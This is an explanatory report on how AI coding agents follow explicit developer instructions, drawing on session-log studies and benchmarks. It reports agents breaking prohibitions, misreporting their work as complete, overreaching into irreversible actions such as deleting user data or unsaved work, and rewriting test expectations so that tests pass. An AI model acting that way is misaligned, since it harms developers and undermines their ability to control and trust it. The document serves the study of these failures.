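# How AI coding agents follow explicit user instructions, including prohibitions

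## What counts as an instruction to a coding agent, and what counts as following it?

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to read a project's files, edit them and run commands until it has carried out a developer's request. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Developers type requests, prohibitions and questions in ordinary language, and often keep a file of standing rules in the project. The agent decides which files to open and which commands to run, sometimes working for tens of minutes at a stretch. MIT's course unit *Agentic Coding* suggests that developers think of themselves as managing an intern, who does the detailed work but needs guidance and occasional correction.

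Misreading an instruction matters more for a coding agent than in a chat, because the agent can delete code the developer wanted to keep or install software nobody approved. Measuring how often agents misread instructions requires deciding which text counts as an instruction and what evidence would show that the agent followed it.

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The program around the model, called the harness, does that. The harness provides the model with a set of tools, finds any tool requests in the model's output, runs those tools and adds the results to the model's next input.

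*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the developer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message without a tool call. A turn runs from the developer's message to that final message and may contain hundreds of tool calls.

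Some of what looks like a coding agent's working habits comes from rules that somebody wrote in English in its system prompt, the standing text that the maker of a harness puts before the conversation. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a working agent built for teaching, whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python and whose system prompt takes 33 lines. Valente noticed the model proposing changes to files it had never opened, so he added a line to the prompt requiring it to read a file before modifying it.

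The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the relevant history each time. An earlier instruction has an effect only if its words, or a summary of them, are still in that text. The context window limits the combined length of the model's input and output. When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at this point. A prohibition typed in the morning may therefore be missing from the prompt by noon. If the agent then breaks the rule, the fault lies in what the harness kept, not in how the model handled a rule it received.

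### Where instructions come from

The message that the developer has just typed is only one source. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, a benchmark that scores agents rule by rule, distinguish six places where an agent finds instructions:

- fixed defaults that the platform inserts at the start of each run;
- the system prompt;
- descriptions of tools, which explain what a tool does and how to use it;
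- descriptions of skills, which are reusable directions that the agent loads when a task calls for them;
- project files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md;
- the user's current request.

Earlier turns in the conversation are also a source of instructions, since the model receives a user's earlier corrections as part of the history. Platform companies, toolmakers, project maintainers and users write separately, and their instructions may contradict one another.

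A project file of this kind, which holds standing rules that the agent reads in each session, is called a context file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that both Claude Code and the command-line version of Codex put this file into a user message before the task. Claude Code also adds a preamble about these rules: "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The model sees the project's code only when the agent opens a file, and the contents arrive as tool output. AI companies train their models to rank tool output below instructions to protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants a command in a web page or a file in the hope that an agent will obey it.

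A sentence phrased as a command is not always an instruction to the agent. A comment in a source file that reads "delete the old tests" has no authority over the agent. In context files, a line can be phrased as a command but only describe the code. Xu and Wu give the example of "Use print() for progress messages", which records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, because it governs what the agent should do and inspecting the code could not prove it out of date.

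Delivering an instruction also does not enforce it. Anthropic tells developers in *How Claude remembers your project* that the model treats a context file as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance. To rule out an action, a developer can use a permission setting or a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. These barriers protect the project, but they also make it harder to tell whether the agent followed the instruction. If a permission setting stops an agent from editing a file, the file is unchanged even though the agent tried to break the rule.

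### One session, four kinds of message

Suppose a developer maintains a small program that reads dates from a file. The program interprets 03/04 as 4 March, but in the file it means 3 April. In one session with a coding agent, the developer types four messages: "Fix the date bug in parser.py", "Do not touch the tests", "If you need a new dependency, ask first" and "Why is this function called twice?" A dependency is an outside library that the program needs to run. The function in the last message reads a date, and the program calls it once to check the input and again to convert it. One of the project's tests still lists 4 March as the right answer. The developer also wants a small change, a few lines that a colleague can review in a minute, but never says so.

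"Fix the date bug in parser.py" is a positive request. The evidence that an agent followed it is that parser.py has changed and the program now reads the date correctly. The agent's closing message is weaker evidence. Bolin explains that every turn in Codex ends with such a message, which signals that the loop has stopped. An agent can fail by adding a special case for the one date the developer noticed, then announcing a fix while every other date is still wrong.

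"Do not touch the tests" is a prohibition, so the evidence that an agent followed it is that the tests have not changed. An agent would break it by rewriting the expected answer in the test that expects 4 March. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent breaks a requirement by doing too little and a prohibition by doing too much. Compliance with a prohibition is also hard to establish. If an agent edited a test, watched it pass and then restored the old version, comparing the files before and after would not reveal the edit, but the log of tool calls would. An agent that never had a reason to open the tests would have left them alone without the rule, so unchanged tests may not show that it was obeying. It is also unclear exactly what "touch" covers. Running the tests presumably does not count, but adding a new test file might.

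"If you need a new dependency, ask first" is a conditional instruction because it applies only when the agent needs a new dependency. To follow it, the agent must ask before installing one and wait for the developer's answer. An agent that installs a date library and mentions it in its closing message has told the developer but has not asked first. The finished files would look the same if it had asked and received a yes, so only a record of the order of events can show whether it followed the instruction. Even that record can be misread, because harnesses by default ask the user to confirm tool calls, as MIT's instructors note. A developer may therefore see a permission request that the harness generated when the model issued the install command without asking.

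An instruction about adding a new library gives the agent nothing to obey or disobey if the fix doesn't need one, and it may not. Huang and colleagues therefore mark each rule as pass, fail or not applicable, and define the compliance rate as the share of applicable rules that the agent followed. If an agent has ten rules, of which four never apply, three are followed and three are broken, its compliance rate is 50%. Counting the four inapplicable rules as passes would inflate the rate to 70%.

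Automatic checks can easily count a rule as followed when it did not apply. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small scripts to check whether agents' saved changes complied with rules in context files. Of the 4,123 scripts they accepted, 62.3% returned "compliant" for changes that involved no relevant file, because a script that checks only for violations finds none when there is nothing relevant to check. The researchers therefore filtered out irrelevant pairs of rule and change before scoring.

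When a user asks "Why is this function called twice?", an agent follows the message by answering without making an edit. It may need to read a lot of code first. Anthropic describes Claude Code's work as three phases, gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that a question might need only the first. An agent fails to follow the message if it treats the question as a complaint and deletes the second call, which in this program removes either the check or the conversion. Questions don't fit easily into schemes built for rules. For example, the seven logical types in Harness-IF include requirements, prohibitions, preferences and permissions, but not questions. People also use questions to make requests ("Why is this still broken?"), so the wording alone doesn't always show whether the user would welcome an edit.

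### What the words ask, what the developer wants, and what the tests check

Unlike the four messages, the wish for a small change is unspoken. A stated instruction is what the developer's words literally ask for, while an intended wish is what the developer wants to happen, whether or not the words say it. Suppose the agent corrects the date, leaves the tests alone, installs nothing and answers the question properly, but also reorganises the whole of parser.py and changes 400 lines. It has followed every stated instruction but ignored the wish. The extra edits are overreach, which is action beyond what the developer asked for. The agent could overreach here because "Fix the date bug" is an underspecified request, meaning that it leaves open a choice that matters to the developer, in this case how much code may change.

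Whether a researcher should count the 400 lines as a failure to follow instructions depends on the counting rule. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which an agent diverged from "the instruction or visible intention". It required a quotation from the conversation for each episode and ruled out inferring any intent beyond what someone had explicitly stated. Under that rule, the rewrite of parser.py would probably count if the developer objected to it in the conversation. If the developer undid the edits by hand without commenting, there would be nothing to quote. The rule keeps researchers from guessing what developers wanted, but it leaves some real disappointments uncounted.

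Voria and colleagues set a narrower standard, because they worked from saved changes and had no conversations to read. They kept an instruction only if it was explicit, named a concrete action, and left evidence in the files. Of 14,902 candidate instructions from context files, 69.3% met the first condition, 58.6% the first two and 44.0% all three. The 44.0% is likely too high, because the language model that sorted the instructions tended to include too much. In the sample that a researcher checked by hand, only 27.7% passed. "Run the linter", for example, fails the third condition. It clearly tells the agent to run a program that looks for errors and lapses of style, but the resulting files don't show whether the agent did so, though a log of commands would. Studies that look only at finished code can therefore show little about whether agents follow instructions on how to work.

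A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected answer. Many benchmarks for coding agents base their main score on whether the finished task succeeds, so an agent can score well without following its developer's instructions. In the example session, one agent fixes the bug and gets every test passing, but it rewrites the test's expected answer, which the developer told it not to do. The agent that follows the prohibition ends with a failing test, because the test still expects 4 March. The best it can do is explain in its closing message why the test is wrong and leave the decision to the developer.

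## How often do agents break explicit instructions in real work?

No one has measured this directly. The closest evidence comes from logs of coding sessions that developers chose to make public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Notre Dame, Vanderbilt and Google, is the most detailed analysis of failures in such logs. The researchers collected episodes in which a developer had to correct an agent or push back against it, and found that in 38.33% of them the agent had broken an explicit instruction. The percentage is a share of these episodes, so it doesn't measure how often agents break instructions overall.

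### From chat logs to 16,118 episodes

Developers recorded the sessions with two tools that log their work with an agent. One, SpecStory, saves each chat as a text file inside the project. The researchers searched for these files on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, and on 30 April 2026 they downloaded 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories (projects' files and their change histories). Another 5,785 sessions, from 198 repositories, belong to a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers in that dataset used a logging tool from a company called Entire. About three-fifths of the combined sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor. The rest took place in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, mostly with Claude Code.

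A language model, GPT-5.4, then read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense next to an instruction in the third. To make long sessions fit, the researchers cut the middle out of long agent messages but kept every word the developer typed. The model wrote a short record with quotations for each breakdown it identified, producing 29,896 records, many of which were wrong. The researchers read 100 and found that the model sometimes flagged behaviour based on its own assessment when the developer had not complained. It also reported failures that the log could not show, such as not editing a file when the log did not include file edits.

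The researchers therefore had the model check, in a second pass, whether the quotations in each record supported its claim. This filter kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%. It seems to have been worthwhile. When the researchers shortened its instructions, it kept more records, and 27 of the 30 extra ones they checked by hand were false.

Two people read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be real episodes. They also read 30 complete sessions and rated how fully the procedure had captured the episodes in them. The average rating was 1.77 out of 2. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the whole procedure on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with the 340 GPT-5.4 had found in the same sessions.

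Sorting the episodes into types was harder. On a sample of 100, the two human annotators chose the same form of failure 79% of the time but the same cause only 65%. GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answer on 84% of forms and 72% of causes. The figures for forms of failure are therefore more reliable than those for causes.

### Seven forms of failure

The researchers built their categories from the episodes and revised them over three rounds. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

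| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreached | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
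| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Many of the broken constraints concern how the agent should work. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop, or marked tasks as done when developers had reserved that decision for themselves. Others concern the size of a change. One developer wanted a minimal database edit to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

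Agents usually misread intent because the request leaves something out. For example, a developer asked whether a page could be paginated, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. In a typical misreport, an agent told a developer that all ten parts of a task were complete and working, but the developer's next message reported a database error in the resulting feature. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, typically by claiming to have met a condition it had not. Overreach includes adding infrastructure that nobody asked for and changing code in response to a question.

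The "explicit constraint" category is looser than the table suggests. The researchers' definition requires an instruction that the developer stated literally, but their example is a developer who wanted help with passwordless login. The agent repeatedly changed the cloud configuration in ways that deleted the store of user accounts or threatened to, and the developer lost user data. According to the record, the agent broke a constraint that it should have inferred once the loss was visible. That constraint is closer to something the developer wanted than to something the developer said, at least until the developer's first furious message. If many episodes are like this one, 38.33% is too high for instructions that were stated literally.

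The second pass may also have favoured this category. Its instructions list specific grounds for rejecting a claim of misread intent or unrequested action when the developer did not object, but no such ground for a broken instruction. The general definition still requires a visible correction.

The most common cause, at 36.49% of all episodes, is "instruction-following failure", which the annotators used when an agent did not follow a clear instruction and nothing in the log explained why. This label accounts for 73.68% of the broken constraints, but it mostly restates the problem. In another 26.85% of episodes, the annotators could not determine the cause. The more informative labels are less common: an underspecified request (15.36%), acting before looking at enough of the project (11.11%), and deliberately doing more than the developer asked (9.47%). Losing track of something from earlier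 in the conversation, which would include a rule dropped in compaction, accounts for 4.30%. In 2.44%, a default habit, such as adding error checks, overrode a stated preference.

### What the 38% is a share of

To calculate how often agents break instructions, a researcher would need two counts:

rate of breaking instructions = instructions broken ÷ applicable instructions given

The study has an incomplete version of the first count and lacks the second. Its 38.33% is instead the share of all episodes that involved a broken constraint. The calculation leaves out instructions that agents followed, because developers have nothing to correct when they get what they asked for.

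The share works out to about 6,180 episodes of broken constraints. How often agents broke instructions depends on how many applicable instructions developers gave across these sessions, and that number is missing. Assuming each episode involved one instruction, agents broke about 31% if developers gave 20,000 and about 3% if they gave 200,000. The published figures don't rule out either rate.

Finding the true number would require reading every session and deciding which sentences were instructions and which of those ever applied. The second pass also rejected claims that depended on files whose contents were missing from the quotations, so a broken standing rule from a context file probably entered the data only when the developer mentioned it in the chat. Benchmarks avoid this counting problem because the researchers write the rules and know how many there are.

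The episode count can also differ from the number of times agents broke instructions. The researchers counted violations of different constraints as separate episodes, so an agent that broke one rule five times in a session might add only one episode.

The data contains about 6,180 episodes in 20,574 sessions, or 30 per 100 sessions. Failures cluster within projects. After a session with a failure of any kind, the probability that the next session in the same repository also contained one was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without one. If the share of sessions with a failure stays roughly constant from one session to the next, these probabilities imply that about two in five sessions contained at least one episode.

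### Do terminal agents break more instructions?

Broken constraints make up 49.49% of episodes in terminal sessions and 32.26% in editor sessions, which makes terminal agents look less obedient. However, developers in the terminal ran into fewer failures overall. The study reports 0.051 episodes per user turn in the terminal and 0.132 in the editor, where a user turn is one message from the developer. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough rate of broken constraints:

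- editor: 0.132 × 0.3226 ≈ 0.043, or about 4.3 per 100 developer messages;
- terminal: 0.051 × 0.4949 ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 per 100 developer messages.

The editor is worse on this measure. The products of the per-turn figures and the shares are approximate, because the researchers appear to have averaged the per-turn figures over sessions, whereas the shares pool all episodes.

The terminal again has the higher rate of broken constraints when they are counted per session instead of per message. The overall share of 38.33% must be a weighted average of the editor and terminal shares, which implies roughly 10,400 episodes in the editor and 5,700 in the terminal. Dividing by the number of sessions of each kind gives about 28 broken-constraint episodes per 100 editor sessions and 34 per 100 terminal sessions. The order changes because terminal sessions are longer, with a median of five developer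 messages against three in the editor, and 59 against 25 at the 95th percentile.

Neither calculation shows which kind of agent follows instructions more reliably, because the two groups of developers used different agents for different tasks and may also have given instructions differently. A terminal user may put ten rules into one long message and then leave the agent to work, while an editor user may send ten short messages with no rules. The data supports a narrower claim, that complaints from terminal users are more often about a broken constraint. This holds within the SpecStory sessions alone, where the shares are 44.75% for terminal users and 32.26% for editor users, so the difference does not come only from combining two datasets.

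### Are agents getting worse at following instructions?

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved a broken constraint rose in both editor and terminal sessions. The share with inaccurate self-reports also rose, though that trend is not statistically significant in either setting alone. The total number of episodes per user turn fell over the same period.

If broken constraints make up a growing share of a shrinking number of failures, they could become more common, less common, or neither. Suppose, for example, that developers hit 20 failures per 100 messages one year and 8 the next, while the share that were broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%. Broken constraints would fall from 6 per 100 messages to 3.6. The actual decline in failures was also steep. The study's fitted line drops by 0.000264 episodes per turn per day, or about 0.12 over the fifteen months,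 nearly as much as the average editor rate of 0.132.

The researchers suggest that training may reward working code more than it rewards following a developer's constraints, because tests make code easy to score. The rising share fits that explanation, but it would also rise if agents improved at everything and fastest at writing code. Some of the overall decline may come from a shift toward terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per message and are concentrated in the later months. That shift would lower the average even if neither kind of agent had changed.

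Broken constraints and faulty code occurred in the same session only 71% as often as they would if the two were unrelated. This suggests that obedience and coding skill are partly separate, so an agent that writes better code will not necessarily follow instructions better.

### Damage and repair

In 90.50% of all episodes, the failure wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust but did no lasting harm. In 8.44% the agent damaged something that was easy to restore, and in 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the damage was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised. One agent finalised a release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

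Among episodes with system damage, 7.82% of those in the terminal affected something outside the project, such as a live website, compared with 1.60% of those in the editor. Terminal agents more often deploy software and call outside services, so their mistakes can affect more systems.

These severity figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. GPT-5.4 agreed least with the human annotators on severity, matching them on only 64% of the sample. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions, its ratings often differed from GPT-5.4's on whether an episode had caused any system damage. Both models classified fewer than 2% of episodes as causing hard-to-reverse damage, but 2% of the full set would be more than 300 cases, rather than 11.

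Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) have a clear resolution in the log. In the others, the problem may have been fixed without anyone saying so. Of the 1,504, agents fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, developers took over in 5.52%, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. The researchers conclude that developers are bearing the burden of these failures before the damage spreads, and warn that this will be harder to sustain as agents work for longer without supervision.

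The warning seems reasonable, but the 2.99% is weak support for it. An episode counts only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. If an agent edits a forbidden file, notices, and restores it before the developer says anything, the developer usually doesn't complain, so the episode isn't counted. This excludes most cases in which agents catch their own mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how often they do.

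### Interruptions, pushback and discarded code

Baumann and colleagues looked more broadly at friction between users and agents. Their September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and, in another 45.7%, pushed back after it had finished, for a total of 50.2%.

Pushback here includes corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work, so it is a poor measure of how often agents break instructions. A "correction" can be a change of mind. The classifier's instructions give the example "on second thought, skip the tests", and an agent that had written the tests as asked would have done nothing wrong. A report that the program still crashes may be about an agent that followed every instruction but wrote bad code.

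Users' reasons for interrupting agents are just as mixed. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. But 14.7% of interruptions came just as the agent finished a plan and was about to start work, a step that makes up only 0.1% of tool calls. Many of those users were probably adjusting the plan before any code changed.

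The labels are also noisy. The model that sorted the messages agreed with human judgement on 79 out of 100 when classifying them only as pushback or not. Two people working independently agreed 94.4% of the time. The true figure could therefore differ considerably from 45.7%.

Most of the terminal sessions in the 20,574-session study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, came from an earlier release of the same dataset. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 41% of turns in that release, while the study found about 5 episodes per 100 turns in the terminal. This eightfold gap comes largely from definitions. Baumann and colleagues count every message that resists or redirects the agent, while the study combines the messages about one breakdown into a single episode and discards the episode if the quotations do not prove it.

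Despite frequent pushback, 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more when a model rated their success from 0 to 100. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and gives precise corrections along the way. For these developers, correcting the agent seems to be a normal part of the work.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code developers kept. They replayed every edit and compared the result with the commit, the version that the developer saved to the project's history. Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived. Agents later rewrote some of the rest, but developers deleted or left out most of it, 29.8% of all lines. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

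A discarded line doesn't show that the agent broke an instruction, because the developer may have wanted a quick experiment or changed their mind. The survival figure has risen from 44.3% in the April release, but this doesn't show that agents have improved, because the two figures cover different groups of developers using a different mix of agents. According to its abstract, that first *SWE-chat* release had 6,000 sessions, about a third of the current total. Since then, the number of repositories has more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions has fallen from 85% to 68.8%.

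### Who is missing from the logs

Everyone in these datasets works in public repositories and allowed a tool to publish their sessions. They are probably early adopters, and they may write instructions more carefully than most people, or complain more readily. About 16% of the sessions in the September release of SWE-chat come from one repository owned by the company that makes the logging tool. The datasets include no private company code, which may have stricter rules about what an agent can touch.

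The logs are also a tiny part of all use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of GitHub Copilot activity from June 2026 that covers 13 million sessions and 3.2 million users. That sample, from one product in one month, has over 600 times as many sessions as the 20,574 in the logs. The study was about computing load and did not examine whether agents followed instructions, but the comparison shows how much more activity the companies that run these agents can see than outside researchers can.

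The logs cannot show which models follow instructions best. SpecStory does not record the model, and in the SWE-chat portion, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses with a recorded model. The sessions end in April 2026, so they do not cover models released since.

The logs may be missing some of the worst sessions. Entire's tool publishes a session only when the developer commits something, so if a developer gives up and throws everything away, no record appears. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if an unrecorded 20% of all sessions had failed completely, the true average success rating would be 58.6 rather than 73.2.

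The biggest gap within the recorded sessions is cases where a developer undoes the agent's work without comment, which leaves the 20,574-session study with nothing to quote. Some of the code that developers deleted in SWE-chat may reflect such corrections, but a deletion alone doesn't show why the developer removed the code.

The number of broken instructions is too low because people didn't comment on some of them. The 38.33% may also be too high as a share of all failures. The researchers expect people to speak up about a broken constraint or unrequested work more often than about a small coding error, which they can fix in the editor. If so, the total omits errors that people fixed without comment, which inflates the share of broken constraints.

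## How can a test tell obedience from coincidence?

Unlike session logs, benchmarks can yield a compliance rate. That rate can be too high if the benchmark counts working code as evidence that the agent followed the rules, or if it includes rules the agent would have followed without being told.

A project's tests may all pass even if the agent installed a library the developer had ruled out, skipped a required review step, or wrote its summary in the wrong language.

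Coincidence is harder to spot. An agent that fixes a one-line bug without creating extra documentation files has kept a rule against them, but it might have done the same without the rule. The direct way to find out is to run the same task with the rule and without it:

effect of a rule = share of runs that comply when the agent has the rule − share of runs that comply when it doesn't

If an agent complies in nine runs out of ten with the rule and eight out of ten without it, the rule made a difference in about one run in ten. Making this comparison for hundreds of rules and a dozen models would take a very large number of runs. Harness-IF uses an approximation that needs fewer runs.

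### How Harness-IF works

Huang and colleagues read public project files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and split the recurring requirements into single rules, each narrow enough to mark as passed, failed or not applicable. They then used language models to generate more rules to fill gaps, and reviewed the additions. The library has 642 rules.

They then built 60 coding items. Each has working files, a task such as fixing a bug in a web service, several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. Each rule appears in one of five places: the system prompt, a tool description, a skill description, a project file or the user's message. The researchers chose each rule's place at random from those where somebody might plausibly write it. For example, a rule about naming branches could go in a project file but not in a tool description.

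Many rules in a pack never apply, so each item yields verdicts on only 10 to 27 of them. The 60 items used 302 rules from the library, of which 256 received at least one verdict. Twelve models each attempted every item three times, producing 2,160 runs and 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts.

To deal with coincidence, the researchers also had nine models run tasks with the rule withheld. Five of the nine were also among the twelve models the benchmark scored. These runs showed what models tend to do without the rule, which the researchers call the prior. When at least five of the nine behaved alike, the researchers labelled the rule as either matching the prior or going against it. This evidence exists for 287 rules, and most of the remaining labels come from human judgement. The library has 115 rules that match the prior, 282 that go against it and 245 that are neutral.

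Against-Prior Accuracy uses only the rules that go against the prior, and leaves out cases where the rule did not apply:

Against-Prior Accuracy = passes on against-prior rules ÷ (passes + failures on against-prior rules)

In an invented example, an agent keeps 90 of 100 applicable rules. Without instructions it would have kept only 70, all of them among those 90, so 30 rules required it to change its behaviour, and it did so for 20. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%, but its Against-Prior Accuracy is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. The agent may have been willing to obey the other 70 rules too, but the test can't show this because obedience and habit would have led to the same result.

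The real measure is coarser than this example because each rule has the same label whichever model is being tested. A rule can be labelled against-prior even if four of the nine models followed it without being told to, so the score still includes some coincidental compliance. Only 44.1% of the against-prior verdicts use labels from runs where the rule was withheld. Another 46.5% use labels based on human judgement, and the origin of the remaining labels is unknown.

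### Scores by model

Every model did worse on rules that went against the prior.

| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
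| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

The average gap of 5.8 points understates the effect, because the "all rules" column includes the against-prior rules, which account for just over half of the verdicts. The average is about 84% on the other rules and 72% on the against-prior rules, a gap of about 12 points.

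The 72% is also good news for developers. If models do tend to act otherwise when nobody tells them, most of that figure reflects the instruction rather than habit, and agents changed their behaviour for roughly seven in ten of the rules that required it.

Claude Opus 4.7 leads both columns, but on against-prior rules Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves above GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.1 moves above Claude Haiku 4.5. These changes mean little because the researchers could not statistically separate any model from the one ranked next to it when they compared models on identical sets of verdicts. A model's accuracy on a single item varied by 15.6 points on average across the three attempts, more than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst models overall.

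### Scores by place and by kind of rule

| Where the rule sat | Rules kept | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3,934 |
| Project file | 79.1% | 11,756 |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 11,072 |
| System prompt | 73.6% | 6,589 |
| User's message | 54.5% | 1,476 |

Every rule that the researchers put in a user's message went against the prior, while the other places had a mixture, so the last row doesn't necessarily mean that agents ignore their users. The 54.5% is low even compared with the 72% average for against-prior rules, but it comes from a small set of different rules, which may just have been harder to follow.

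The same problem affects the other rows. One rule appeared in both a project file and a skill description. Agents followed it in all 144 verdicts when it was in the project file and in 67.0% of 103 verdicts when it was in the skill description, but the tasks differed even though the rule was the same.

A separate experiment compared places more fairly. The researchers put two contradictory rules in two places and swapped them between runs, so that neither rule always had the better position. Across 916 runs with nine older models, agents followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message most often, with the three places tied. Tool descriptions came next and skill descriptions last. Agents therefore follow most rules in a skill description when nothing contradicts them, but tend to drop them when something does. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, all about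 style, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full order.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the rules by logical form. Agents followed 76.0% of commands, 79.4% of numeric limits, 79.7% of conditional instructions and 90.6% of preferences. Preferences may score highest because they often describe what a model would do anyway.

The "commands" figure combines requirements with prohibitions, so it doesn't show which of the two agents break more often. The closest comparison is between rules that agents break by doing too much (prohibitions and upper limits) and rules they break by doing too little (requirements, conditional requirements and minimums). Agents broke the first kind in 20.8% of cases and the second in 23.8%. These rates are close, and the second kind makes up 77.1% of all failures mainly because the benchmark has more than three times as many verdicts on it.

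When rules were grouped by subject, agents did worst on those about the form of their output (70.9%) and best on those about quantities (82.6%). One agent replied in the wrong language because it had copied the language of the surrounding files.

### Keeping single rules and keeping all of them

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the share of individual rules that agents kept and the share of tasks in which they kept every rule. The second measure matters because a developer who sets twelve rules usually wants all twelve kept. The benchmark has 217 tasks in 34 software environments, and agents attempted them in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid). People wrote 72 of the tasks, and a language model expanded the set from those.

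Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 32.7 on average. To write it, the researchers had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt the task 16 times and logged everything the model received, including text that the harness inserts and the user never sees. GPT-5.1 then proposed checks from each log and merged them into one list. People reviewed the lists with a model's help and checked a fifth of them by hand. Three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) scored each agent by reading the full record of its work and answering each question. The results below average their verdicts and exclude conditional checks that never applied.

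| Model | Single checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 12.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

Neither score is adjusted for what an agent would have done without the instruction, so some of the passes in the middle column are probably coincidences.

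Some drop from the middle column to the right-hand one is unavoidable. If an agent keeps each rule with probability p, and keeping one rule has no bearing on the others, it keeps all n rules with probability pⁿ. For an agent that keeps each rule 95% of the time:

- with 12 rules, 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, so it keeps them all about 54% of the time;
- with 33 rules, 0.95³³ ≈ 0.18, so it keeps them all about 18% of the time.

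To keep all 33 rules even half the time, the agent would need to keep each one about 98% of the time.

The results in OctoBench are better than this formula predicts. With a pass rate of 85.6% on 32.7 independent checks, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass every check in about 0.6% of tasks, but it did so in 28.1%. Checks that never applied explain some of the difference, since they make n smaller. But n would have to fall to about 8 for the formula to give 28.1%, and it seems unlikely that three-quarters of the checks never applied.

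A likelier explanation is that failures cluster. If an agent never creates a required file, it breaks every rule about that file. Huang and colleagues count only one failure in such cases to limit the effect of a single missing file on the score. Clustered failures affect fewer tasks than the same number spread evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 80.9% of checks in both Claude Code and Kilo, but it passed every check in 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code and only 4.4% in Kilo. Clustering could explain that difference, although the checklists in the two harnesses may also have differed in length.

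At the same average compliance rate, differences in difficulty between rules lower the chance that an agent keeps them all. An agent that always keeps eleven of its twelve rules and keeps the twelfth 40% of the time averages 95%, but it keeps all twelve only 40% of the time. An agent that keeps every rule in 19 sessions out of 20 and none in the twentieth also averages 95%, but it keeps all twelve 95% of the time. A developer who knows only that the average is 95% can therefore conclude only that the agent keeps all twelve rules between 40% and 95% of the time. The 54% figure assumes that the rules are equally hard and independent.

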